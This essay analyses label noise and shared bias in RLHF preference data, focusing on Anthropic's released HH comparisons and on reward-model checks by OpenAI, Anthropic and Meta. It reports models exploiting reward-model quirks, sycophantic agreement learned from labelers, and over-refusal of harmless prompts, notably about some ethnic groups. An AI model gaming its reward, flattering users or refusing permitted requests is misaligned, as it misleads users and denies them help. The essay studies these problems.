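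OpenAI's other test split the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. The researchers trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. According to the main text, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out, a gap of only 2.8 points. An appendix reverses the two figures. The main text is probably right, since it describes the result as a small decrease and a model should do better on people whose choices it has learned from.

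A large gap would have meant that the reward model had learned the habits of particular labelers. Since OpenAI's whole team had about 40 people, each group probably had about eight, so one person's habits could still be diluted by the other seven. All five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. A preference they all shared would raise both figures without widening the gap. Suppose that a tenth of the pairs contain a confident wrong answer, and that every labeler picks it. A reward model that has learned to favor confidence would match the labelers on all of those pairs, while one that favors the truth would match them on none and score 10 points lower.

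It is hard to tell whether the reward model's 72.4% accuracy is good, because no model can predict arbitrary choices. If labelers were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, their agreement rate and the best possible reward model's accuracy would both be about 72.6%. If every pair were equally hard, the same agreement rate would allow an accuracy of 84%. Assuming that OpenAI measured the two rates on similar pairs, the reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than 11 points below it.

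### Anthropic's split-half test

Anthropic tested what happened when a language model was trained to score highly on a reward model. The researchers split their roughly 140,000 base and rejection-sampling comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. They repeated this for seven sizes of language model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

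At first, the two reward models' scores rose together. After the language model had written about 150,000 answers during reinforcement learning, the reward model used to train it began to give higher scores than the one used only for evaluation. From that point, part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting quirks of a single reward model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

This test can detect what one reward model learned by accident from its half of the data, including chance patterns in random errors. But Bai and colleagues warn that it is not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. If labelers in both halves liked answers with web addresses, both reward models would score such answers higher. The language model would then write more of them, and both scores would rise even if the answers were no better. The point where the curves separate shows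 when one kind of exploitation became visible, but exploitation of a shared error could have begun much earlier.

The test was also weaker than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI kept each labeler's work in a single group. Anthropic describes splitting the data but doesn't mention separating the labelers, so most of its prolific labelers probably contributed to both halves. Splitting by labeler would have let the test detect individual habits as well.

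Anthropic also asked labelers to compare versions of its final model from different points in training. Their preferences were much weaker than the reward model's scores had predicted. Three things could have caused this:

- **Different conversations.** The reward model had scored single answers at the end of existing conversations, while labelers talked with the models from the beginning.
- **Scores that don't add up.** If one answer scores 2 points more than a second, which scores 2 points more than a third, the first should beat the third 98% of the time. Real preferences may be less extreme.
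- **Exploited flaws.** The language model may have found answers that the reward model liked and labelers did not.

When the researchers had the reward model score the labelers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared, so the change in conversations accounted for that part. New judgments by labelers are a better check than a second reward model because people may notice a flaw that both models miss. But these judgments come from the same pool of labelers, who would still approve anything they had wrongly approved before.

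### Meta's accuracy by strength of preference

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing and reported how often its reward models predicted the labeler's choice at each strength of preference.

| Reward model and test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
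| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

Meta's explanation is that choices between similar answers depend on subtle details and the labeler's taste. It argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the model. The results fit Meta's explanation and suggest that weak preferences contain a lot of random error, or at least a lot of variation that a reward model could not learn.

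The lowest figures also provide some evidence about shared error. If most unsure labelers had picked the longer answer, a reward model could have learned to do the same and predicted their choices correctly much more than 55% of the time. That makes a strong habit of this kind less likely, though not impossible, because a model also trained on clearer choices may have learned a different rule. The test could not have detected a habit of picking whichever answer appeared first, because a reward model scores each answer separately, without information about the order.

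The 94.3% at the other end of the table means that the reward model nearly always predicted which answer a labeler strongly preferred. The same labeler made each choice and rated its strength, under the same guidelines that shaped the training data. If labelers felt strongly that a harmless answer was dangerous, a reward model that had learned their view would still be scored as correct.

Meta came closer to changing the instructions when it tested each reward model on the other's task. On strong preferences about helpfulness, the safety model was 64.6% accurate, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. On strong preferences about safety, the helpfulness model was 89.9% accurate, so a model trained mainly for helpfulness also scored the less safe answer lower in most of these pairs. But each model's training data included some of the other's comparisons, so this was not an independent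 check.

### Checks against an outside standard

Anthropic ran two checks on its reward models that did not use its labelers' choices as the correct answers. The first used comparisons that its researchers had assembled earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in a test by Google researchers. The second used a public collection of a few thousand conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The reward model gave harmful replies lower scores than harmless ones.

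These results make it unlikely that Anthropic's labelers had taught the reward model something badly wrong about helpfulness or harm in general. However, in its three most confident mistakes on the researchers' comparisons, the model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance, as with the question about presidential elections. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the unfamiliar style of the text may have caused the mistakes, but they show the kind of error that an outside answer key can reveal.

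Meta compared its scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no sign that the two were diverging. This is a stronger check than splitting one dataset in half because it draws on other companies' labelers and different instructions. It still would not have detected a preference shared by labelers everywhere, such as a liking for confident answers.

The most direct outside check is to have new people judge the original pairs carefully and see where they disagree with the labels. Other researchers later did this with Anthropic's comparisons, the only ones available.

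## What happened when Anthropic's released comparisons were judged again

When Anthropic published its paper in April 2022, it released the helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the red-teaming ones later. Both are now public. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) counts 160,800 training comparisons and 8,552 test comparisons. About 73% concern helpfulness.

Each comparison has a conversation, an answer marked "chosen" and an answer marked "rejected". The chosen answer is the one the labeler picked in the helpfulness part, but the one the labeler passed over in the red-teaming part, where labelers picked the more harmful answer. Researchers such as Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, therefore treat "chosen" as meaning the less harmful answer. Yeh and Li write that red teamers picked the less harmful answer, which contradicts Anthropic's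 paper. A chosen answer can still be a bad one, and Chehbouni and colleagues found only 11.8% of the chosen red-teaming answers they read acceptable.

None of the studies that judged the data again reports using the strength of labelers' preferences or any labeler identifier, and neither appears in their descriptions of the data.

### What a labeler identifier would show

Anonymous labels don't show whether all labelers share a bias or only a few have it. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. Every labeler might pick it 60% of the time, or a fifth of the labels might come from people who always pick it and the rest from people who ignore length and pick it half the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). If only a few labelers have the bias, the company could remove most of it by dropping them, but if all of them share it, hiring more people like them would not help.

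For the same reason, the correlation between labelers' errors, ρ, cannot be estimated. That would require knowing who made each error, and with anonymous labels we can't tell whether two errors came from the same person. This matters especially for Anthropic's data because about 20 people did much of the early work.

Anthropic did include identifiers in another release. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 transcripts of attempts to provoke a model. Each includes the red teamer's anonymous number (0 to 318), the platform they worked on and their own rating of the attempt's success. The transcripts don't record choices between two answers. If some of the same conversations appear in both releases, matching the text might recover identifiers for part of the red-teaming comparisons, but none of the relabeling studies reports trying this. The helpfulness comparisons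 would still lack identifiers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses identifiers in two other datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to check whether each person rated similar prompts consistently. The median person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of those differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical. Even this rough check can't be done on comparisons without knowing who made them.

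### Students judge 720 pairs again

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, half from each part. Two students judged each pair. The students had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately did not define "quality".

The students did the task in two ways at different times. In one, they saw a single answer and scored it from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and either picked one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or picked neither. Dsouza and Kovatchev wanted to test the common belief that comparing two answers gives more reliable data than scoring them separately. To compare the results, they treated the answer a student scored higher as that student's choice, or counted it as neither if the scores were equal.

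| Judgments compared | Same result | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two students, both scoring separately | 54% | 0.38 |
| One student's direct choice and the same student's scores | 60% | 0.50 |

Direct comparison had no clear advantage. A student who did both tasks reached the same result only 60% of the time, barely more often than two students who both compared the answers directly. The difference is larger after correcting for chance, but students still often disagreed with their own earlier judgments.

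Much of the gap between the students' 59% agreement and OpenAI's 72.6% comes from the students' option to choose neither answer, which they did 20% of the time. They picked opposite answers on 19% of pairs, and on another 22% one student picked an answer and the other picked neither. From these figures, both students picked an answer on about 69% of pairs and picked the same one on about 50%, so they agreed about 72% of the time when both picked an answer.

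Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task and the choice of judges than on the pairs themselves. They called a pair ambiguous if two students were at least 3 points apart. Few pairs were ambiguous in both tasks, and the size of the disagreement in one task correlated only weakly (0.2) with its size in the other. If some pairs were inherently too close to judge, the same pairs should have been ambiguous in both tasks. But with only two students per pair, a careless click could make a pair look ambiguous in one task but not the other, which would also weaken the correlation.

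The researchers then tried language models as judges. For eight models with at most 8 billion parameters, they measured how predictable each answer was to the model and counted the more predictable one as its choice. Most pairs of models agreed very closely (chance-corrected agreement above 0.8), but their agreement with the students was only moderate. The researchers also asked four of the models directly for a judgment, and those judgments matched the students' even less well. These were small models, and agreement with people rose with size, so the result may not apply to the best current ones. Still, it shows that judges with similar training can agree with one another much more than with people.

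The paper reports how well the new judges agreed with each other, which measures how hard the task is. It does not report how often they agreed with Anthropic's labelers, so it does not measure how many of the original labels were wrong.

### Eight reward models vote on the labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the original labels using reward models instead of people. Eight models with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, each scored both answers. A model counted as agreeing with the label if it gave the chosen answer the higher score.

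| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Red teaming | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

A majority of the eight reward models disagreed with about 26% of the labels (21% in the helpfulness part and 39% in the red-teaming part). If each model had chosen by coin flip, a majority would have disagreed with 36% of labels, so the red-teaming figure alone is weak evidence of a problem with the labels. But all eight would have disagreed with only 0.4% of labels by chance, and they actually did so for 7%. Either something is wrong with many of those labels or the models share faults.

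Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table. These judges could also say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they explained each decision. They agreed with a label more often when more reward models had agreed with it.

The researchers then looked at the cases in which all eight reward models and at least two of the three people had opposed the label. They classified 64% as clear mistakes by the original labeler. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggested talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one recommended a dog bed and toys. The remaining 36% were matters of taste, differences in standards, or pairs in which both answers were harmful or wrong. Elsewhere, Yeh and colleagues say this group contains 64% of all human mistakes, but their table doesn't support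 that.

If the sample is typical, less than 5% of Anthropic's labels (64% of 7.1%) are clear mistakes that all eight reward models disagreed with. Some labels that at least one reward model agreed with must also be clear mistakes, but the study doesn't estimate how many.

In the red-teaming part, the people rejudging the comparisons often found both answers bad, typically because both gave harmful advice or both were irrelevant or wrong. Yeh and colleagues argue that the original labelers had to choose at random in such cases, and recommend a "both are bad" option. They overlook that Anthropic dropped choices at the weakest level of its preference scale, which should have removed many random ones. A "both are bad" option would still have been useful, because a labeler can strongly prefer one of two terrible answers.

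### What cleaning the data did

Yeh and colleagues used the votes to make a cleaned dataset called HH-Clean. They reversed every label that matched none of the eight reward models' votes, removed the red-teaming comparisons whose labels matched only one to three votes, and kept everything else.

They trained one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the original data and another on HH-Clean. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts. The copy trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. It also correctly predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, against 72% for the other copy, but each copy had its own test set. Higher accuracy is expected after cleaning, which removes labels that are hard for models to predict.

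The 77% is better evidence, but the judge, GPT-4o, was not independent of the cleaning. Six of the eight reward models were trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o prefer similar answers, the cleaning would have moved the data toward those preferences, and GPT-4o would have rated the result more highly for that reason.

Yeh and Li later compared 13 cleaning methods and found that removing suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. This result is relevant to how many of the suspect labels were wrong. If nearly all of them were, reversing them should work at least as well as removing them, because it adds correct labels. If half were wrong, reversing them would leave just as many errors as before. The figures below are the average scores that a separate reward model gave to language models trained on the cleaned HH data.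 Without cleaning, the score was 6.00.

| Labels treated as suspect | After removing them | After reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed by all of six reward models | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| Opposed by more than half of the six | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| Opposed by GPT-4o | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| Least supported by reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 5.25 |

Reversing labels worked better than removing them only when all six reward models had opposed the labels. The 2024 study found the same for labels opposed by all eight reward models. Labels that every reward model opposes may therefore be mostly wrong, while those that a single judge opposes are a mix of right and wrong. But small differences in the table mean little. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels by the method in the last row, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear pattern.

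One method they tested ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 or so prompts that seemed most complex, less than 4% of the data. The model trained on these won or tied 76% of comparisons with the model trained on everything, a higher rate than for any method that used reward models or GPT-4o to find bad labels. Removing data can evidently improve a model even when there is no reason to think the removed labels were wrong, which makes it hard to treat improvement as proof of bad labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no ground truth, so they could not say how many bad labels a method missed or how many good ones it removed.

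### An estimate of 39%

The highest recent figure is 39%, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that finds data points whose labels are probably wrong, and it flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 items in Anthropic's data.

The 39% apparently refers to individual answers rather than comparisons. The number of items is exactly twice the number of training comparisons, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair and treated each answer as good or bad. But a labeler who picks the better of two poor answers hasn't said that it is good. Suppose every original choice was correct, but in 78% of pairs both answers were good or both were bad. One answer in each of those pairs, or 39% of all answers, would then seem mislabeled. The true share of mistaken comparisons could therefore be far lower than Cleanlab's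 figure.

### When a contradicted label is wrong

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as treating labels as evidence about which answer is better, partly because the company chose labelers for their sophisticated conversation. On that view, a better-informed judge can show that a label was wrong. But if labels are meant to record what a particular group prefers, another group's different preference doesn't make them wrong.

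Even some of the "clear" mistakes are debatable. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen answer talks about board games and offers to invent one. The rejected answer suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Yeh and colleagues' main text rewords the question so that the user asks for other activities, which makes the rejected answer clearly better. But the user might have meant other board games. The chosen answer names no games, so it is weak on either reading, but the original labeler wrote the question and knew which meaning was intended, while the new judges had to guess.

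The red-teaming criteria also differed: Anthropic's labelers picked the more harmful answer, while Yeh and colleagues' judges considered both harmlessness and helpfulness. Suppose one answer is a useful explanation with a slight risk and the other is nonsense. A red teamer would pick the explanation as more harmful, which makes the nonsense "chosen". A judge who considers helpfulness would reverse the label, and neither person would have made a mistake. This may explain part of the higher rate of contradiction in red teaming.

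Conversely, a new judge may agree with a wrong label. Five of the eight reward models in the 2024 study had been trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Yeh and Li describe the six models they chose for their later study as uncontaminated, but one, ArmoRM, was among those five.

A reward model trained on Anthropic's labels can still catch random mistakes, but it would repeat the ones labelers share. Suppose labelers make random mistakes on 170 of 1,000 comparisons and all pick a confident wrong answer on another 100. A perfect judge would contradict 270 labels. A reward model that had learned to score confident answers higher would contradict only the 170 random mistakes, and the other 100 labels would be counted as reliable. If researchers removed the contradicted labels, the shared mistakes would rise from 10% of the data to 12%. If a few labelers had correctly rejected the confident answers,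 the reward model would contradict their labels.

### How much of the noise looks random

The students' judgments suggest roughly how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone. If every pair had a right answer and the students' mistakes were independent, their 72% agreement would mean each was wrong on about 17% of pairs. If Anthropic's labelers were equally inconsistent, a perfect judge would contradict about 17% of their labels.

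The students saw equal numbers of helpfulness and red-teaming pairs. On the same mixture, a majority of the eight reward models contradicted 30% of the labels. Ordinary inconsistency could account for a little more than half of these contradictions. The rest could come from different standards, mistakes that Anthropic's labelers shared, or errors by the reward models. If the reward models' majority vote were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the labelers' mistakes, it would contradict 30% of the labels even if the labelers shared no mistakes (0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.2).

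A 17% rate of random mistakes is plausible, judging by how often people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. That is the expected rate if each choice has a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference. The sample is small, and the study was about how models use what they remember about a user, so the figure may not apply to Anthropic's labelers. Some of the 17% also reflects individual taste rather than random mistakes.

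So most of the noise that these studies measured looks random or specific to individual people. This is little help in estimating how much shared error the data contain, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the labelers will agree with them. A pattern among the contradicted labels, such as labelers repeatedly picking the longer answer or the one with a web address, would be better evidence of shared error. None of the relabeling studies reports checking for such a pattern.

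## Systematic preferences in Anthropic's released comparisons

Other researchers have looked for shared preferences directly, by finding features that chosen answers have in common. Finding such a feature doesn't show what caused it. Labelers may all have believed the same false claim or liked a certain style. The task can also create a pattern that nobody intended. In the red-teaming part, where the less harmful answer counted as better, polite answers would tend to win even if every labeler enjoyed bad language.

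### What predicts a chosen answer

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find features that distinguish the answers, rather than starting with a suspected bias and measuring it, as most studies of this kind do. For each pair, they turned both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description, which a smaller model checked against 300 other pairs.

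For the HH data, 24 descriptions passed this check, and 15 of the features they describe predicted the labels. The table lists some of the largest effects, with the difference in length between the two answers held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone without profanity | +14 points | 11% |
| No mention of robots, aliens or being human | +10 | 6% |
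| A closing question such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
| Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a specific answer | −14 | 23% |
| Going along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |

A change of −14 points could mean that an answer wins 43% of the time when it has the feature and 57% of the time when the other answer has it.

The effects for profanity and for violent or illegal requests probably come mostly from the red-teaming task. Movva and colleagues write that Anthropic's labelers prefer to deflect unethical requests, whereas on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points. Anthropic's red teamers were following instructions, though, so their choices show that they could often recognize harm but are weak evidence of whether they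 would have wanted a refusal themselves.

The task doesn't explain the dislike of uncertainty as easily. In red teaming, an evasive answer is usually the less harmful one, so it should tend to win. The effect probably comes from the helpfulness part, where it may be stronger than the pooled figure of 14 points.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that labelers like false confidence, because the feature combines expressing doubt with failing to answer. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they found a similar feature, which GPT-5 described as deflecting a question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. A labeler who prefers a useful reply to "I don't know" has not made a mistake. Labelers may also have been following Anthropic's graded examples, which favored direct answers too.

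Even so, Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, and they cite earlier research in which training on the HH data increased overconfidence. To show that the labelers themselves made an error, researchers would need pairs in which the confident answer was wrong and the hesitant one right. Movva and colleagues left out most questions with objectively correct answers, so their data can't include many such pairs.

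Some of the other effects look like matters of taste or coincidence. A closing offer of more help adds no information, but a labeler can reasonably prefer it as friendly. Answers that mention children gained 8 points, probably more because of the subjects of the conversations than any opinion about children. Anthropic had told labelers to penalize false claims to be human, which may partly explain the effect of the feature for robots and human status, although that feature also seems to cover honest statements about being a machine. None of the 24 features concerns web addresses, so the analysis provides no evidence for or against Anthropic's report that labelers often chose answers with dead links.

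These figures can't show how strongly Anthropic's labelers preferred longer answers, because Movva and colleagues held length constant after earlier work found that people often prefer them. It would be easy to count the words in the released answers but harder to interpret the count, since a longer answer may win because it gives more help. The count also wouldn't show whether Anthropic introduced a preference for elaborate answers by selecting people who wrote sophisticated messages.

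The features also leave most of the labelers' behavior unexplained. Movva and colleagues scored how well each method predicted the winner of each pair, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the HH data, a reward model scored 0.789 and the features scored only 0.587, which is 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On Chatbot Arena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement. One likely reason is that the HH data combine two tasks with opposite aims, so deflecting a question can help an answer in one part and hurt it in the other. Another of their predictors improved from 0.647 to 0.674 when it took account of how each answer related to its prompt, which fits this explanation. Labelers may also share preferences that the 24 short feature descriptions don't capture.

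### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants and identified human preference data as a possible cause. If labelers prefer answers that support their own views, a model trained on those preferences will learn to flatter users.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this idea with a stricter definition, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They sampled up to 50,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether each claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what they said.

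Besides the HH data and Chatbot Arena, the study covered Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split each choice into pairs.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Chosen answer more agreeable, leaving out equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH data (18,060 pairs) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
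| Chatbot Arena (12,759) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (32,891) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the datasets by subtracting the "less agreeable" column from the "more agreeable" one. The HH data have the largest gap, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 for Chatbot Arena. HH's gap is larger only because fewer of its pairs were equal, as the last column shows. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it equally often in both datasets. A reward model that learned only this preference would score the more agreeable answer a little over a third of a point higher.

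Some of these choices look like errors, not just a taste for agreement. In about 15% of the HH comparisons, or roughly 2,700, exactly one answer agreed with the user when it should have challenged them. Labelers chose that answer 58% of the time. In another group of about 2,600, which may overlap with the first, exactly one answer challenged the user without good reason, and labelers rejected it 59% of the time. Labelers who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both faults. Anthropic's labelers tended to avoid unwarranted challenges but not unwarranted agreement, as one would expect if they liked agreement in general and users were sometimes right.

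The researchers interpret their results more mildly, concluding that they weaken the simple explanation that labelers teach models to flatter. Over the whole HH sample, the chosen answer was only 2.3 points more likely than the rejected one to agree inappropriately. They are right that most of the comparisons don't teach flattery, since the two answers did not differ on this point in 85% of them. But they acknowledge that a reward model could learn a general link between agreement and high scores from the many cases in which agreeing was appropriate. It might then also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

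The size of the preference depended on what the user had said. In the HH data, the gap was 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions or work and 14.5 for valid factual claims. For claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 when the claim was invalid and 14.7 when it was contested. The gap shrank from 12.5 points when little was at stake for the user to 2.9 when a lot was at stake. On Chatbot Arena, it grew with the stakes, from 7.8 to 16.3.

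Anthropic's labelers may have been more careful when a bad answer could do real damage, but the red-teaming task might also produce this result. The researchers describe the labelers' job as picking the more helpful answer, which is true only of the helpfulness part. If their sample also includes red-teaming comparisons, many of the high-stakes claims would come from people trying to make the model endorse something harmful, and the less agreeable answer would win by design.

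Anthropic's setup suggests why labelers preferred answers that agreed with the user. They judged replies to their own messages, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with them, and few people enjoy being corrected. But the contributors to Community Alignment also started their own conversations, and they had almost no preference for agreement. The answers they compared all came from one model, which the dataset's creators had prompted to express different values, so the answers may have differed in other ways that mattered more. The datasets differ too much to show which part of Anthropic's procedure, if any, caused the preference.

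Labelers may also have disagreed about what they were judging. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Someone using the second meaning would consistently choose validating answers, so a consistency test would not reveal the problem. Fixing it would require a clearer question rather than a more careful labeler.

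The exact figures depend on the grading model; the HH gap was 7.1 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 9.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any two of the three graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the two answers were equally agreeable. Random grading errors would make a real preference look smaller, so the true gap could be larger. But the comparison doesn't adjust for length or quality, and some agreeable answers may have won for those reasons.

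### What won in the red-teaming part

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the answers marked as better in red teaming. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then classified a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen answers. They accepted the red teamers' ideas of what was harmful and checked only whether the model had declined to go along.

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
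- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The answer was harmless because the model had failed. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model did what the red teamer wanted, and the rejected answer was presumably worse.

Only one author classified each conversation, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The differences are large enough that moderate disagreement wouldn't change the overall findings.

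These proportions reflect the answers on offer more than the labelers. If red teamers always identified the more harmful answer correctly, a harmful answer could be chosen only when both were harmful. If the two answers were independent, about 66% of all answers would have been harmful, since 0.66² is about 0.44. If the two were always both harmful or both harmless, the figure would be 44%. Either figure is plausible for early models in conversations that continued from the more harmful answer.

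The audit also changes the likely explanation for the evasiveness that Anthropic noticed in its early assistants. About four in five of the harmless answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found were failures to answer, rather than the flat refusals that Bai and colleagues thought earned high scores on red-teaming prompts. Red teamers were told to pick the more harmful answer, so when one chose a racist joke over "I don't understand", the reward model learned to score the confused answer higher.

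The two parts of the data also differ greatly in subject. Automated analysis found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the red-teaming part. The only topic they shared was labelers' small talk with an assistant. A reward model could therefore often predict from the subject alone whether labelers usually preferred evasive answers.

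The red-teaming prompts ranged from violent crime to a question about what the model would spell with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues blame this range on Anthropic's decision not to define harm. A definition would probably have excluded the alphabet soup question, but Anthropic wanted variety, and a strict list of harms might also have excluded real dangers that its researchers hadn't thought of.

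### Training on the data with and without red teaming

To see what models learn from these comparisons, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that had received no extensive safety training. The training data were the helpfulness part alone, the full HH data, and a version that left out every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes unsafe requests and harmless questions with alarming words. The table shows how often each model refused.

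| Model and prompts | Helpfulness only | Full HH data | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, safe prompts | 0% | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Large, unsafe prompts | 0% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe prompts | 0% | 16% | 17% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe prompts | 1% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B, safe prompts | 0% | 26% | 21% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe prompts | 1% | 63% | 59% |

Adding the red-teaming comparisons caused the refusals, since models trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone almost never refused. The three models that did refuse also learned to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones to some extent, because they refused the unsafe ones much more often.

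Many of these refusals may have been confused answers. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which would include "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. Training on the full data apparently made the models fail to answer more often, as one would expect if 44.5% of the chosen red-teaming answers were failures.

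Their training method probably strengthened the habit. Before training each model on the comparisons, the researchers trained it for one pass to imitate the chosen answers, which treats even the confused and harmful ones as good examples. Anthropic's reward model was trained only to score a chosen answer above the rejected one. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the way many later researchers have used the data, but an uncertain guide to what happened in Anthropic's own assistant.

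### Why some groups met more refusals

The most troubling result is that refusal rates varied widely by identity term. Chehbouni and colleagues rewrote 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination for each of 50 terms, making 2,500 prompts. After training on the full HH data, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

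The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate some groups with harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" occur more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" occur more often in the helpfulness prompts. In line with this, removing every comparison whose prompt contained an identity term lowered refusals for almost all the groups.

On XSTest as a whole, the same change reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models. It also made all three refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the effect may come from having less red-teaming data. The study didn't test removing an equal number of comparisons at random, which would have shown how much the identity terms mattered.

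If the association is real, the selection of prompts could explain it even if labelers judged every pair correctly, as with Llama 2 and the word "bomb". If red teamers mentioned African Americans mainly when they were trying to get racist answers, the less harmful reply would usually be an evasion, and a model could learn to evade whenever the term appears. Judging the same pairs again would not reveal this problem.

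The data don't support attributing this to the demographics of the people who did the red teaming. Most of Anthropic's general workers were white and almost none identified as Hispanic, but a more diverse group with the same instructions might have used the same terms to provoke the model.

### How later papers used the data

By the time of the audit, researchers had cited Anthropic's paper more than 1,000 times and trained more than 200 models on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed 100 of the citing papers, which they selected by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. That ranking favors well-known work, so the sample doesn't represent every user of the data.

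Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Most either used the comparisons as a benchmark for training methods or cited the project as background. When the comparisons are used as a benchmark, a method scores better if it fits the labels more closely, including any preference for evasive answers.

Half of the papers also mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a drawback of making models safe. Bai and colleagues presented the trade-off as a possible limitation of their data, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that later authors often treated it as inevitable. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that some of the conflict comes from poor data. For example, a model that refuses a harmless question about Hispanic people becomes less helpful without becoming safer, unlike one that refuses to explain how to kill someone.

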